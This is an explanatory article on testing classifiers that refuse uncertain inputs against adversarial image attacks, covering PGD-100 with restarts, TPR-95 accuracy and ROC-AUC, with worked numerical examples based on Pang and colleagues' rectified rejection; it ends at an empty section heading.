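# Testing adversarial-example rejectors with PGD-100 attacks, TPR-95 accuracy and ROC-AUC

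## Adversarial examples and classifiers that can refuse to answer

An image classifier takes a picture and returns a label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "truck". An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly, within a stated limit, to make the classifier get it wrong. A rejector gives each input a certainty score and withholds the classifier's label when the score falls below a threshold. To test a rejector against attack, researchers alter the test images to cause mistakes, run them through the classifier and rejector, and measure how well the refusals line up with the mistakes. Pang and colleagues (2022), in *Two Coupled Rejection Metrics Can Tell Adversarial Examples Apart*, ran a version of this test with a 100-step attack and two metrics, TPR-95 accuracy and ROC-AUC.

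### How a faint change alters the label

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They started with images that a network labelled correctly and searched for the smallest change that would make it give a wrong label they had chosen. They got AlexNet, an image-recognition network of the time, to label randomly chosen pictures "ostrich" by making changes that are hard to see. Random noise does much less harm. On handwritten digits, a network was still right 51% of the time with noise so heavy that the digits were barely readable, while far fainter adversarial changes reduced accuracy to zero.

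Why should a carefully chosen change work so much better than a random one? Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave an answer that needs only a weighted sum. Suppose a classifier computes a score $w \cdot x$ from the $n$ pixel values of an image $x$, with weights $w$. An attacker who adds a change $\eta$ gets

$$w \cdot (x + \eta) = w \cdot x + w \cdot \eta .$$

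Suppose the attacker changes every pixel value by the same small amount $\varepsilon$, raising it where the weight is positive and lowering it where the weight is negative. Every change then raises the score, by a total of $\varepsilon m n$, where $m$ is the average size of a weight and $n$ is the number of pixel values. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values (three colours per pixel), so with $\varepsilon = 8/255$ the score rises by about $96m$. Changing a single pixel value from its minimum to its maximum would typically move the score by about $m$. Random noise pushes the score up about as often as down, so most of its effect cancels. Deep networks are not weighted sums, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they behave linearly enough for the same method to work, and their one-step attack based on it fooled a wide range of them.

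### Threat models

An attacker who can change every pixel freely can get any label, so a claim about robustness means little without a limit on the changes. The threat model sets that limit. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues), a public benchmark of robust classifiers, defines the threat model as a set of allowed changes, usually all changes $\delta$ whose size $\lVert\delta\rVert_p$ is at most some $\varepsilon$. Most researchers measure size in one of two ways.

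The $\ell_\infty$ limit caps the change to each pixel value separately. Image files commonly store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and classifiers usually receive these numbers divided by 255. A limit of 8/255 means that each red, green or blue value may move up or down by at most 8 levels, so a red value of 120 may end anywhere from 112 to 128. The attacker may change all 3,072 values at once.

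The $\ell_2$ limit caps the overall length of the change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each value. The usual limit for small images is about 0.5, which Pang and colleagues write as 128/255. An attacker could use all of it to shift one colour value by 128 levels, which breaks the $\ell_\infty$ limit of 8/255, or spread it evenly over the image, which shifts each value by about 2.3 levels. Moving every value by 8 levels meets the $\ell_\infty$ limit but makes the change more than three times as long as the $\ell_2$ limit allows. Neither threat model contains the other, so a classifier that resists attacks under one may still fail under the other.

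Researchers choose these limits so that no allowed change should alter the true label. A picture of a frog with every value shifted by 8 levels is still a picture of a frog, so a classifier that now returns "deer" is wrong. Croce and colleagues call resistance to such small changes necessary but not sufficient for robustness, since real changes to an image, such as a rotation or a shift in colour, can be large by either measure.

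### Adversarial training

The most successful defence so far has been to train on attacked inputs. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote it as a problem with two nested parts:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right].$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the network's parameters, $y$ for the true label of image $x$, $S$ for the threat model and $L$ for the loss, a number that grows as the network's answer gets worse. The inner part is the attack, which finds the allowed change that increases the loss most. The outer part is ordinary training on the changed images. Nobody can solve the inner part exactly for a large network, so Mądry and colleagues approximated it with projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes repeated small steps towards higher loss while keeping the change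 within the allowed limit.

Their best network for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 32-by-32 colour photographs in ten classes, classified 46% of attacked images correctly. Later methods have done better, though not by a wide margin on networks of moderate size. Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt (2026), in *Robustness Meets Uncertainty*, trained one CIFAR-10 architecture by seven methods under the same conditions. With basic data augmentation, the seven networks classified 84% to 88% of clean images correctly, and 50% to 56% under AutoAttack, a strong combination of four attacks, at the usual limit of 8/255.

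An adversarially trained classifier thus labels only about half of attacked images correctly, and its labels alone don't show which ones.

### The option of refusing

In some applications, a refusal does much less harm than a mistake. *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection* (2023) gives the example of self-driving cars, where abstaining is often far safer than acting on a wrong prediction. According to *Multi-pathology Chest X-ray Classification with Rejection Mechanisms* (2025), Chow formalised the trade-off between errors and refusals in theoretical work before deep learning, and Geifman and El-Yaniv later applied the approach to deep networks.

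Formally, a rejector consists of a score $M(x)$ and a threshold $t$:

$$\text{output}(x) = \begin{cases} \text{the predicted label} & \text{if } M(x) \ge t,\\ \text{"don't know"} & \text{if } M(x) < t. \end{cases}$$

The rejector doesn't change the classifier's label for $x$. It only lets the label through or withholds it. If $t$ is very low, everything gets through, and the system's accuracy equals the base accuracy, which is the accuracy on all inputs before any refusals. Raising $t$ produces more refusals, and if the score is informative, the error rate will be higher on the refused inputs than on all inputs. Accuracy on the answered inputs is not enough to judge a system, because one that answers only its three easiest images may well score 100%. *Learning to Verify* (2026) notes that researchers consider the quality of the answers jointly with the fraction of inputs that get one.

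### What should a rejector catch?

A rejector could aim to refuse attacked inputs, meaning anything an attack has returned, even if the classifier labels it correctly. Or it could aim to refuse misclassified inputs, whether or not anyone has tampered with them. These two aims lead to different tests.

For a classifier without adversarial training, it hardly matters whether a rejector targets attacked or misclassified inputs, because a strong attack makes the classifier mislabel nearly every attacked image. Pang and colleagues target misclassified inputs because they work with adversarially trained classifiers, which label more than half of the attacked CIFAR-10 images correctly. Rejecting every attacked image would also reject those correctly labeled ones.

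Suppose a classifier correctly labels 5,500 of 10,000 attacked images and 8,500 of 10,000 clean ones. A perfect detector of attacked inputs would refuse every attacked image, including the 5,500 labeled correctly, and accept every clean image, including the 1,500 labeled incorrectly. A perfect detector of mistakes would refuse only the 4,500 mislabeled attacked images and the 1,500 mislabeled clean ones, so the system would make no errors on the images it answered.

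Whether the classifier labels more than half of attacked inputs correctly depends on the attack. Under AutoAttack, Pang and colleagues' ResNet-18 (a common network of modest size) had a base accuracy of 48.62% on CIFAR-10. Their argument still holds, because it requires only that the classifier gets a large share of attacked inputs right, so that refusing them all would be wasteful. However, a rejector that accepts correctly labelled attacked images gives no warning of failed attacks, which someone who runs a face-recognition gate may want to know about.

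### Confidence, true confidence and R-Con

The simplest score to use for $M(x)$ is confidence, which the classifier already produces. For each input $x$, a classifier such as ResNet-18 returns a probability $f(x)[k]$ for every class $k$. The predicted class $\hat{y}$ is the one with the highest probability, and that probability, $f(x)[\hat{y}]$, is the confidence.

The confidence score is the probability of the class the model predicts, so it can be high even when that class is wrong. In an early example from Goodfellow and colleagues, adversarial training cut a digit classifier's error rate on attacked inputs from 89.4% to 17.9%, but its average confidence on the attacked inputs it still got wrong was 81.4%. Rejecting inputs with confidence below 0.8 would still have let many of those mistakes through.

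*Addressing Failure Prediction by Learning Model Confidence* (Corbière, Thome and colleagues, 2019) proposed using the probability of the true class, $f(x)[y]$, instead of confidence. Pang and colleagues call this probability true confidence. Suppose the picture shows a dog. If the classifier gives "cat" 0.6 and "dog" 0.3, confidence is 0.6 and true confidence is 0.3. If it gives "dog" 0.6, both are 0.6. Confidence is the same whether the answer is wrong or right, but true confidence is lower for the wrong answer.

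Because the probabilities add up to 1, an answer must be right if true confidence is above 1/2, since no other class can have more. If true confidence is below $1/K$, where $K$ is the number of classes, some other class must have more than $1/K$, so the answer is wrong. For CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, the answer is therefore always right above 0.5 and always wrong below 0.1. Between these values it can be right or wrong, although Corbière and colleagues found very little overlap between the two on clean images. A rejector that accepted only answers with true confidence above 0.5 would never accept a wrong answer, but it would refuse some correct ones.

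The obvious trouble is that computing true confidence requires the true label, and anyone who had that would not need a classifier. So it has to be estimated. Pang and colleagues do this with rectified confidence, or R-Con:

$$\text{R-Con}(x) = f(x)[\hat{y}] \cdot A(x).$$

$A(x)$ is a correction between 0 and 1, computed by an extra learned part of the network. The best possible correction is the ratio of true confidence to confidence, $f(x)[y] / f(x)[\hat{y}]$, since multiplying confidence by this ratio gives true confidence. For a correct answer, the ratio is exactly 1 and confidence doesn't change. For the dog mistaken for a cat, the ratio is 0.3/0.6 = 0.5, which lowers the confidence of 0.6 to an R-Con of 0.3. Corbière and colleagues had already considered using this ratio itself as a score. They trained a separate confidence network on top of a finished classifier. Pang and colleagues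 instead train the correction together with the classifier, by adding a term to the adversarial training loss that pulls R-Con towards true confidence, and call their method rectified rejection (RR).

Pang and colleagues chose not to train a yes-or-no detector of mistakes because a yes-or-no target discards the information that confidence already gives about how certain a prediction is. Such a detector still outputs a number between 0 and 1, but one mistake may get a lower number than another only because it was easier to fit in training, so the number is a poor basis for ranking inputs. True confidence gives the correction a graded target. The correction may not come close to that target on a new image, and nobody can check this for a single input without the label. Pang and colleagues also prove that, when the correction is accurate enough, confidence and R-Con together separate right answers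 from wrong ones. These are the "two coupled metrics" of their title, though in the main experiments they reject on R-Con alone.

### The rejectors compared and the test

Pang and colleagues compared RR with three families of rejector. The first computes statistics on the features, the internal numbers by which a trained network represents an image, and gives a low score to inputs whose features look unusual. Kernel density (KD) measures how densely training examples cluster around the input, local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) measures how the distances to its nearest neighbours grow, and GDA and GMM fit bell-shaped distributions to the features. The second family trains the rejector jointly with the classifier. It includes SelectiveNet, which adds a selection output to the network and trains both parts to balance accuracy against the number of refusals, as well as energy-based detection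 (EBD), CARL, ATRO and CCAT. The third rejects inputs when the classifier's confidence falls below a threshold. Its classifiers are trained by PGD-based adversarial training, by CCAT or by TRADES, a variant that balances accuracy on clean images against agreement between clean and attacked predictions. Most methods in the first two families were designed for classifiers without adversarial training. Pang and colleagues applied them to adversarially trained classifiers and retuned their settings, which makes them stronger baselines than the originals.

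The main test evaluates every combination of training method and rejector on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18. It uses clean images and images attacked within three separate limits: $\ell_\infty$ 8/255, $\ell_\infty$ 16/255 and $\ell_2$ 128/255. For RR, adversarial training with PGD or TRADES used only the $\ell_\infty$ 8/255 limit, so the other two limits test how well the protection carries over to attacks not used in training. The attack is PGD with 100 steps and 10 restarts, each from a new random starting point. The test reports TPR-95 accuracy and ROC-AUC for each of the four settings. TPR-95 accuracy is the accuracy on accepted inputs when the threshold keeps 95% of the correctly classified ones. ROC-AUC is the chance that a random correctly classified input scores above a random misclassified one, with ties counted as half.

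These numbers come from an oblivious attack, which is designed to fool the classifier without accounting for the rejector. It therefore isn't designed to raise $M(x)$ on the images it causes the classifier to mislabel. Pang and colleagues call such attacks "normal" and report separately on adaptive attacks, which target the classifier and the rejector at once.

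## Projected gradient descent with 100 steps and 10 restarts

An oblivious attack needs only an image, its true label and the classifier. Projected gradient descent (PGD), which also supplies the attacked images for adversarial training, changes the image in steps that aim to increase the loss. If a step leaves the allowed region, PGD moves back to the nearest allowed image. It is called "descent" because increasing the loss is the same as decreasing its negative.

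For an attacked image $x'$ with true label $y$, the usual loss is cross-entropy, $L(x', y) = -\log f(x')[y]$, which depends only on the true confidence $f(x')[y]$. When true confidence falls from 0.9 to 0.1, the loss rises from 0.11 to 2.30.

### The algorithm

Let $x$ be the original image, with pixel values between 0 and 1, and let $x^t$ be the attacked image after $t$ steps. The attacker chooses a limit $\varepsilon$ and a step size $\alpha$. One run goes like this:

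1. Pick a random starting point $x^0$. Under the $\ell_\infty$ limit, add to each pixel value its own random number between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$. Under the $\ell_2$ limit, pick a random direction and move a random distance of at most $\varepsilon$ along it. Clip the result to the range from 0 to 1.
2. Compute the gradient $g$ of the loss at $x^t$. It holds one number per pixel value: how fast the loss rises as that value goes up.
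3. Take a step. Under $\ell_\infty$, the new point is $z = x^t + \alpha \cdot \text{sign}(g)$, so every value moves by exactly $\alpha$, up or down. Under $\ell_2$, it is $z = x^t + \alpha \cdot g / \lVert g\rVert_2$, so the whole image moves a distance $\alpha$ along the gradient.
4. Project $z$ back into the allowed region. Under $\ell_\infty$, reset any value that is more than $\varepsilon$ from its original to the nearest allowed value. Under $\ell_2$, if the total change $z - x$ is longer than $\varepsilon$, shrink it to length $\varepsilon$ and keep its direction.
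5. Clip every value to the range from 0 to 1, so that the result is still a valid image. This gives $x^{t+1}$.
6. Go back to 2 until the run has taken 100 steps, then return the last image.

Both versions of the step ignore the gradient's size, which helps because the gradient can be tiny when the classifier is very sure of the right answer, and a step proportional to it would barely move the image. Mądry and colleagues chose the sign version for their $\ell_\infty$ attacks because it makes the step size simpler to set. The original value already lies between 0 and 1, so the clipping in 5 never moves a value away from it and can't break the limit.

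### One pixel value, step by step

Take again the red value of 120, which the 8/255 limit keeps between 112 and 128. With a step size of 2/255 it moves 2 levels at a time. Suppose the random start puts it at 123. (Real starting points are rarely whole numbers.)

| Step | Sign of the gradient | After the step | After projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | + | 125 | 125 |
| 2 | + | 127 | 127 |
| 3 | + | 129 | 128 |
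| 4 | + | 130 | 128 |
| 5 | − | 126 | 126 |
| 6 | + | 128 | 128 |

The third step overshoots, and projection brings the value back to the edge of the allowed range, where it stays as long as the gradient is positive. In the fifth step the gradient's sign flips because the other 3,071 values have also changed, and they determine whether a higher red value at this pixel raises the loss.

Clipping makes no difference to this pixel, but it would to one that starts at 252. The limit alone would let that value rise to 260, and clipping stops it at 255.

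Four steps in one direction take a value from the centre of the range to the edge (122, 124, 126, 128), and eight take it from one edge to the other. A run of 100 steps is therefore 25 times the number needed to get from centre to edge. Most of the steps go into revising the combination of values, as individual values settle at one edge or the other and some switch sides.

### What the settings control

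The name "PGD-100" specifies only the number of steps. *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2019) describes two 20-step attacks from earlier work that could both be called "PGD-20". The first has a step size of 0.007 (about 1.8/255), while the second has a step size of 0.003 (about 0.8/255) and always starts from the unchanged image. With a perturbation limit of 8/255, the first needs at least five steps to get from the original pixel value to the limit, and the second needs at least eleven.

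More steps give the attack more chances to improve an image, but computation grows in proportion. Step size is harder to choose because neither larger nor smaller steps always make the attack stronger. If the steps are too small, the run may end before the image has changed enough, and if they are too large, it keeps jumping over the combinations of pixel values that would work. According to *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), the best step size and the number of steps needed vary substantially between defences and between attacks.

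Pang and colleagues used a step size of 2/255 for $\ell_\infty$ and 16/255 for $\ell_2$, though their appendix on attack settings mistakenly names $\ell_2$ for both. The 2/255 must belong to $\ell_\infty$, because they pair it with the $\ell_\infty$ limit of 8/255 when they report a 1,000-step version of the attack, and the example command in their public code uses the same pairing. That leaves 16/255 for $\ell_2$, where the limit is 128/255 and eight steps lead from the centre to the edge.

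Swapping the two step sizes would make the attack very different. An $\ell_\infty$ step of 16 levels is as wide as the whole range from 112 to 128, so each step would move every value to one edge or the other. With an $\ell_2$ step of 2/255, getting from the centre to the limit would take 64 of the 100 steps.

The attacker also chooses between an untargeted attack, which succeeds if the classifier returns any wrong label, and a targeted attack, which succeeds only if it returns one particular wrong label. In the PGD code of Torchattacks, a library of attacks, targeted mode replaces the true label with the target label and flips the sign of the loss, so the same uphill steps make the target more probable. Pang and colleagues' main test is untargeted, so for a picture of a dog, any of the nine other CIFAR-10 labels counts as a success.

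Untargeted cross-entropy attacks can fail because they lower the true class's probability without choosing a class to replace it. If the probability of "dog" falls from 0.5 to 0.2 and the lost 0.3 spreads over nine other classes, "dog" may still rank first. Some attacks therefore use a different loss, such as the margin between the true class and the highest-scoring other class, and adaptive attacks add a term for the rejector.

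*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide to testing defences, recommends that researchers report all such settings and explain how they chose them, because different choices can change an attack's success rate by an order of magnitude.

### Why start again?

A deep network's loss is non-convex (strictly, non-concave, since the attack maximizes it). It has many peaks within the allowed region, and a run tends to climb whichever one it starts near. If there were only one peak, a run from any starting point would climb towards it, and a second run would be unnecessary.

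Mądry and colleagues explored these peaks by running PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. The peaks were about as far apart as random points in the allowed region, and the loss dipped between them. But they had very similar loss values, and no run found a loss far above the rest.

Restarts can help even if all the peaks are about equally high. One reason is that a small difference in loss can be enough to change the label when an image is close to the boundary between two classes. Suppose a single run has a 20% chance of finding a harmful change to some image. Ten independent runs then have a chance of $1 - 0.8^{10}$, or 89%. With a 5% chance per run, ten runs have a 40% chance. Restarts don't help if the chance is zero, either because no harmful change exists or because the gradients point the wrong way from every start.

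Restarts are also useful against rejectors because two peaks with the same loss can get quite different certainty scores. Cross-entropy depends only on the probability of the true class. Suppose that probability is 0.1 at both peaks, giving a loss of 2.30. At one peak, a single wrong class may hold the remaining 0.9, for a confidence of 0.9. At the other, three wrong classes may share it equally, for a confidence of 0.3. A rejector with a confidence threshold of 0.5 would accept the first mistake and reject the second.

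*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* reports that at least 10 random starting points had proved effective in earlier work, and *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* recommends repeating any attack with a random start several times on each image. Here, "10 restarts" means ten runs in total, including the first. Without random starts, ten runs against a classifier that has no randomness of its own would all return the same image.

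Restarts don't have to be independent. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) describes an attack that searches for the smallest adversarial change to an image. Each restart begins half as far from the original image as the best adversarial example found so far, so later runs search closer to the original.

### The cost

Each step needs one gradient, which takes a forward pass through the network to get the loss and a backward pass to get the slope for every pixel value. With 100 steps and 10 restarts, each image needs 1,000 gradients. A full attack on the 10,000 images in the CIFAR-10 test set therefore needs 10 million. Pang and colleagues' main test repeats the attack under three limits, so it needs 30 million gradients for each trained classifier.

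Computing the attack's 10 million gradients is practical. Pang and colleagues report that adversarial training of a ResNet-18 on a single graphics card took about 316 seconds per pass through the training data. Each pass covers 50,000 images, with ten gradients per image for the attack and one for the training update, or about 1,700 gradients per second. At that speed, 10 million gradients would take a little over an hour and a half.

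Because an oblivious attack doesn't use the rejector, the same attacked images can test every rejector built on the same classifier. KD, LID, GDA and GMM all work on a trained network, so a tester can attack that network once and score the images with all four methods. An adaptive attack would need a new run for each rejector.

Other attacks use far more gradient steps. Pang and colleagues also ran a multi-target attack, which targets each of the nine wrong classes in turn with 100 steps and 20 restarts, or 18,000 steps per image. Marius Mosbach, an outside evaluator, tested *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (2019) with 100 steps and 1,000 restarts on 1,000 images, a tenth of the test set, for a total of 100 million gradients.

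PGD runs the same number of steps on every image, which is wasteful because some images are misclassified within a few steps and others are never misclassified, however long the attack runs. *Practical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive Auto Attack* (2022) calls this even allocation unreasonable. Its attack uses the loss as a rough guide to which images are hard, and runs fewer steps on those so as to break more of the others. It also criticises random starting points for slowing the search down. *Efficient Robustness Evaluation via Constraint Relaxation* changes the projection instead, letting the image go beyond the perturbation limit for a while before resetting it. On 105 robust models, this attack had a higher success rate than AutoAttack and spent about a sixteenth of the time on backward passes.

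### Ten candidates, one image

Ten restarts produce ten attacked versions of each image. To measure a plain classifier's base accuracy, the tester only needs to know whether any of the ten fooled it. *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* checks after every step of every restart, which would give a PGD-100 attack with ten restarts 1,000 chances to fool the classifier on each image. But a rejector has to score a specific image, so the tester needs a rule for choosing one of the candidates.

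The tester can choose among the candidates by at least three plausible rules. They can take any misclassified candidate (for instance, the first one found), the candidate with the highest loss, or the misclassified candidate with the highest rejector score, which is the mistake most likely to get through. SecML-Torch's *Restarts and Ensembles*, a tutorial for a library of attack tools, covers the first two. It computes accuracy and success rates across runs, and separately builds a set of attacked images by choosing the highest-loss version of each.

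Here are three invented candidates for a picture of a dog, with R-Con as the rejector's score:

| Candidate | Predicted label | Probability of "dog" | Loss | Confidence | R-Con |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | cat | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.45 | 0.38 |
| B | cat | 0.05 | 3.00 | 0.60 | 0.15 |
| C | deer | 0.15 | 1.90 | 0.80 | 0.60 |

The classifier is wrong on all three candidates. A tester who chooses the first misclassified candidate gets A, one who chooses the highest loss gets B, and one who chooses the highest rejector score gets C. With a threshold of 0.5, the rejector refuses A and B but accepts C. With a threshold of 0.3, it also accepts A. The same runs can therefore count as a mistake caught or a mistake missed, depending on how the tester chooses the candidate.

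The highest-loss rule favors R-Con in particular. Cross-entropy is the negative logarithm of true confidence, so the highest-loss candidate always has the lowest true confidence. R-Con estimates true confidence, so if its estimate is good, the rule selects the misclassified candidate that is easiest for R-Con to reject.

The highest-loss rule can also miss a successful attack. Suppose the correct class is "dog" and two runs produce different candidates. On the first, the classifier gives "dog" a probability of 0.35 and no other class more than 0.2, so it is right, with a loss of 1.05. On the second, it gives "dog" 0.45 and "cat" 0.5, so it is wrong, with a loss of 0.80. The rule picks the first candidate, and the image counts as correctly classified even though one of the runs fooled the classifier.

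The classifier gets some images right in all ten versions, so "any misclassified candidate" can't be used to choose a version of them. These images still need a score, because the correctly classified images determine the threshold for TPR-95 accuracy. Picking the highest rejector score would be odd, since the rejector accepts that version most readily. An attacker who wanted correct answers to be rejected would pick the lowest score.

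Randomised defences need more careful testing. *Boosting Adversarial Robustness using Feature Level Stochastic Smoothing* (2023) describes a classifier that adds random noise internally and can refuse to answer. It will probably refuse even a clean image at least once if it is run on that image enough times. A tester who counts an image as lost after any single failure would therefore count chance failures as successful attacks, so the paper's evaluation uses a fixed set of noise samples for each attack.

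Pang and colleagues don't state which candidate their attack keeps for each image, either in the paper or in the instructions that come with their code. They built that code on an earlier public codebase for adversarial training, in which the attack keeps the candidate with the highest loss. They may well have used the same rule for their results, but they could have changed it.

When evaluating a finished classifier, the earlier codebase also stops changing an image as soon as the classifier gets it wrong. This saves computation and doesn't affect base accuracy, but it would matter for a rejector. An image that has only just crossed the boundary between two classes has nearly equal probabilities for both, so its confidence can't be much above one half. Running all 100 steps could push the wrong class's probability much higher. Pang and colleagues don't state whether they kept this early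 stopping either.

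## What TPR-95 accuracy measures

For each attacked image, the tester now has a label, which is right or wrong, and a certainty score from the rejector. TPR-95 accuracy turns these into a single percentage:

1. Take the inputs that the classifier labels correctly. These are the positives.
2. Set the threshold so that the rejector accepts 95% of the positives. Pang and colleagues put this as rejecting at most 5% of them.
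3. Apply that threshold to all the inputs, right and wrong.
4. Report the percentage of accepted inputs that have the right label.

The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of positives that a test accepts. The tester fixes this rate at 95% beforehand, then measures the accuracy of the labels the system lets through. Pang and colleagues report 58.21 for RR under the $\ell_\infty$ limit of 8/255, which means that 58.21% of the labels the system let through were right.

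The classifier in the earlier example labels 5,500 of 10,000 attacked images correctly. Keeping 95% of the correct ones leaves 5,225. If 3,600 of the 4,500 mistakes also score above the threshold, the system accepts 8,825 images, and its TPR-95 accuracy is 5,225/8,825, or 59.2%. The rejector has removed 900 wrong answers and 275 right ones, so accuracy rises from 55% even though fewer right answers remain.

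### Measures with similar names

Researchers who want to catch attacked inputs often report the detection rate at 95% specificity. The tester sets the threshold so that the detector flags 5% of clean inputs, then reports the share of attacked inputs that it flags. This is a true positive rate at a fixed false positive rate, and every attacked input counts as a positive, whether or not the classifier gets it right. Melis's *Source code for secml.ml.peval.metrics.c_metric_tpr_at_fpr* implements the general version for a security library, with a stricter default false positive rate of 1%.

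The false positive rate at 95% TPR is more closely related to TPR-95 accuracy. When the positives are correctly classified inputs, the two measures use the same threshold, but the false positive rate is the share of mistakes that the rejector accepts, so lower is better. Zhu and colleagues use it to study how well a network's scores predict its own mistakes. With their baseline method, the small network MobileNet-v2 had a rate of 45.62% on CIFAR-10, so a rejector would have accepted nearly half of the network's mistakes.

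Here is an invented test with 40 images. The classifier labels all 40 correctly when they are clean, and 20 of the 40 correctly after an attack. The table counts the images by certainty score:

| Certainty score | Clean | Attacked, label right | Attacked, label wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 or more | 30 | 8 | 2 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 8 | 5 | 4 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 2 | 6 | 8 |
| Below 0.4 | 0 | 1 | 6 |

To compute TPR-95 accuracy on the attacked images, the tester chooses a threshold that keeps 95% of the correctly classified ones, which here means 19 of 20. A threshold of 0.4 does this, but it also keeps 14 of the 20 misclassified images, so the accuracy is 19/33, or 57.6%. The false positive rate at 95% TPR is the fraction of misclassified images kept, which is 14/20, or 70%.

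At 95% specificity, the detector can flag at most 2 of the 40 clean images, which puts the threshold at 0.6. At that threshold, it flags 21 of the 40 attacked images, a detection rate of 52.5%. The classifier labelled seven of those 21 correctly, but they still count as successful detections.

So the same scores give 57.6%, 70% and 52.5%. The first is the share of answers that are right and the last is the share of attacks that the detector catches, but the two are easy to confuse in a results table. Wizwand's public leaderboard *Adversarial Detection on CIFAR-10 PGD-10 (l∞, ε=8/255) (test)* lists RR at 61.48 in a column headed "TPR-95". A reader who knows the detection literature could reasonably take this to mean that RR catches 61% of attacks, but the figure is the accuracy on accepted inputs that Pang and colleagues report for a larger network.

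The term "true positive rate" has no fixed meaning here, because researchers disagree about which outcome is positive. *Boosting Adversarial Robustness using Feature Level Stochastic Smoothing* treats rejection as positive, so a high true positive rate there means that the system rejects most of what it should reject. The detectors library has a function for the false positive rate at a fixed TPR, 95% by default, but it takes lists of rates that the user has already computed, so the user decides which outcome is positive.

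### Separating the rejector from the classifier

TPR-95 accuracy depends on how many mistakes the rejector removes and also on how many there were to begin with. Let $A$ be the base accuracy, $t$ the share of correct predictions that the rejector accepts, and $f$ the share of wrong predictions that it accepts. Out of all inputs, a fraction $At$ are correct and accepted, and a fraction $(1-A)f$ are wrong and accepted. The accuracy on accepted inputs is therefore

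$$\text{acc} = \frac{At}{At + (1-A)f}.$$

In the invented test, $A = 0.5$, $t = 0.95$ and $f = 0.7$, which gives $0.475/0.825$, or 57.6% again.

If the rejector accepts right and wrong predictions at the same rate, as it would if it rejected images at random, then $f = t$ and the formula reduces to $\text{acc} = A$, the base accuracy. If it rejects every mistake, then $f = 0$ and it scores 100%, whatever the base accuracy.

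To judge the rejector on its own, solve for the ratio of $f$ to $t$. Multiplying out the fraction gives $\text{acc}\,(1-A)f = At\,(1-\text{acc})$, and so

$$\frac{f}{t} = \frac{A\,(1-\text{acc})}{(1-A)\,\text{acc}}.$$

This ratio measures how readily the rejector accepts wrong predictions compared with right ones. A rejector no better than chance has a ratio of 1, and a perfect one has a ratio of 0. The right-hand side contains only the two accuracies, so the ratio can be computed from any results table that gives both, without knowing the threshold or the rejection rate.

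The same equation is perhaps easier to remember in terms of odds:

$$\frac{\text{acc}}{1-\text{acc}} = \frac{A}{1-A} \cdot \frac{t}{f}.$$

The classifier supplies the first factor, the odds that an answer is right before any refusals. The rejector multiplies those odds by $t/f$.

### What the published numbers imply

Pang and colleagues report both accuracies in a preliminary experiment that compares confidence with true confidence. They tested two CIFAR-10 networks, one trained normally and one trained adversarially, on clean images and under a 10-step PGD attack. The accuracies below are theirs, in percent, and the ratios follow from the formula.

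| Training | Inputs | Base accuracy | TPR-95 accuracy, confidence | $f/t$ | TPR-95 accuracy, true confidence | $f/t$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Clean | 95.36 | 98.40 | 0.33 | 100.0 | about 0 |
| Standard | PGD-10 | 0.22 | 0.18 | 1.22 | 100.0 | about 0 |
| Adversarial | Clean | 82.67 | 87.39 | 0.69 | 96.55 | 0.17 |
| Adversarial | PGD-10 | 53.58 | 57.23 | 0.86 | 88.75 | 0.15 |

Consider confidence on the adversarially trained network. On clean images the ratio is

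$$\frac{0.8267 \times 0.1261}{0.1733 \times 0.8739} \approx 0.69,$$

so for every 100 correct predictions in a hundred that get through, about 69 wrong ones in a hundred do too. Under attack it rises to 0.86. Confidence still sorts right from wrong, but only a little better than chance.

The rejector contributes only 3.65 points of the 57.23% TPR-95 accuracy. Random refusals would have scored 53.58%, and a perfect rejector would have added 46.42 points to that, for a score of 100%.

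Base accuracy also explains most of the drop from 87.39% on clean images to 57.23% under attack. If confidence had sorted the attacked images as well as it sorts the clean ones, with a ratio of 0.69, the score under attack would have been 62.6%. Worse sorting therefore accounts for about 5 of the 30 points lost, and the classifier's additional mistakes account for the other 25.

Under attack, the TPR-95 accuracy of true confidence, the ideal that R-Con approximates, falls from 96.55% to 88.75%, even though its ratio improves slightly, from 0.17 to 0.15. The whole fall comes from lower base accuracy.

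With standard training, true confidence reaches a TPR-95 accuracy of 100%, even though the classifier gets only 0.22% of the attacked images right. Pang and colleagues explain that such networks tend to be very confident whether they are right or wrong. If the network gives its predicted class 0.95, true confidence is 0.95 when the prediction is right and at most 0.05 when it is wrong, so almost any threshold separates the two. The system therefore scores 100% by rejecting nearly every image.

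Their main results table, which covers the PGD-100 attack, leaves out base accuracy, so readers can't compute the ratio from it. Some entries still show how much the classifier matters. At the $\ell_\infty$ limit of 8/255, GDA has a TPR-95 accuracy of 52.67%, only 5.5 points below RR with the same kind of adversarial training. But GDA's ROC-AUC is 0.461, so it scores mistakes above correct predictions slightly more often than the reverse, and most of its 52.67% must come from the classifier underneath.

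ATRO ranks correctly classified inputs above misclassified ones more reliably than KD does, with a ROC-AUC of 0.654 against 0.588, but its TPR-95 accuracy is only 36.04% against KD's 53.12%, probably because its base accuracy is low. Someone choosing a complete system may well prefer the one with KD, and TPR-95 accuracy is a fair guide to that choice, but it is a poor guide to which rejector to add to an existing classifier.

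### Which inputs set the threshold?

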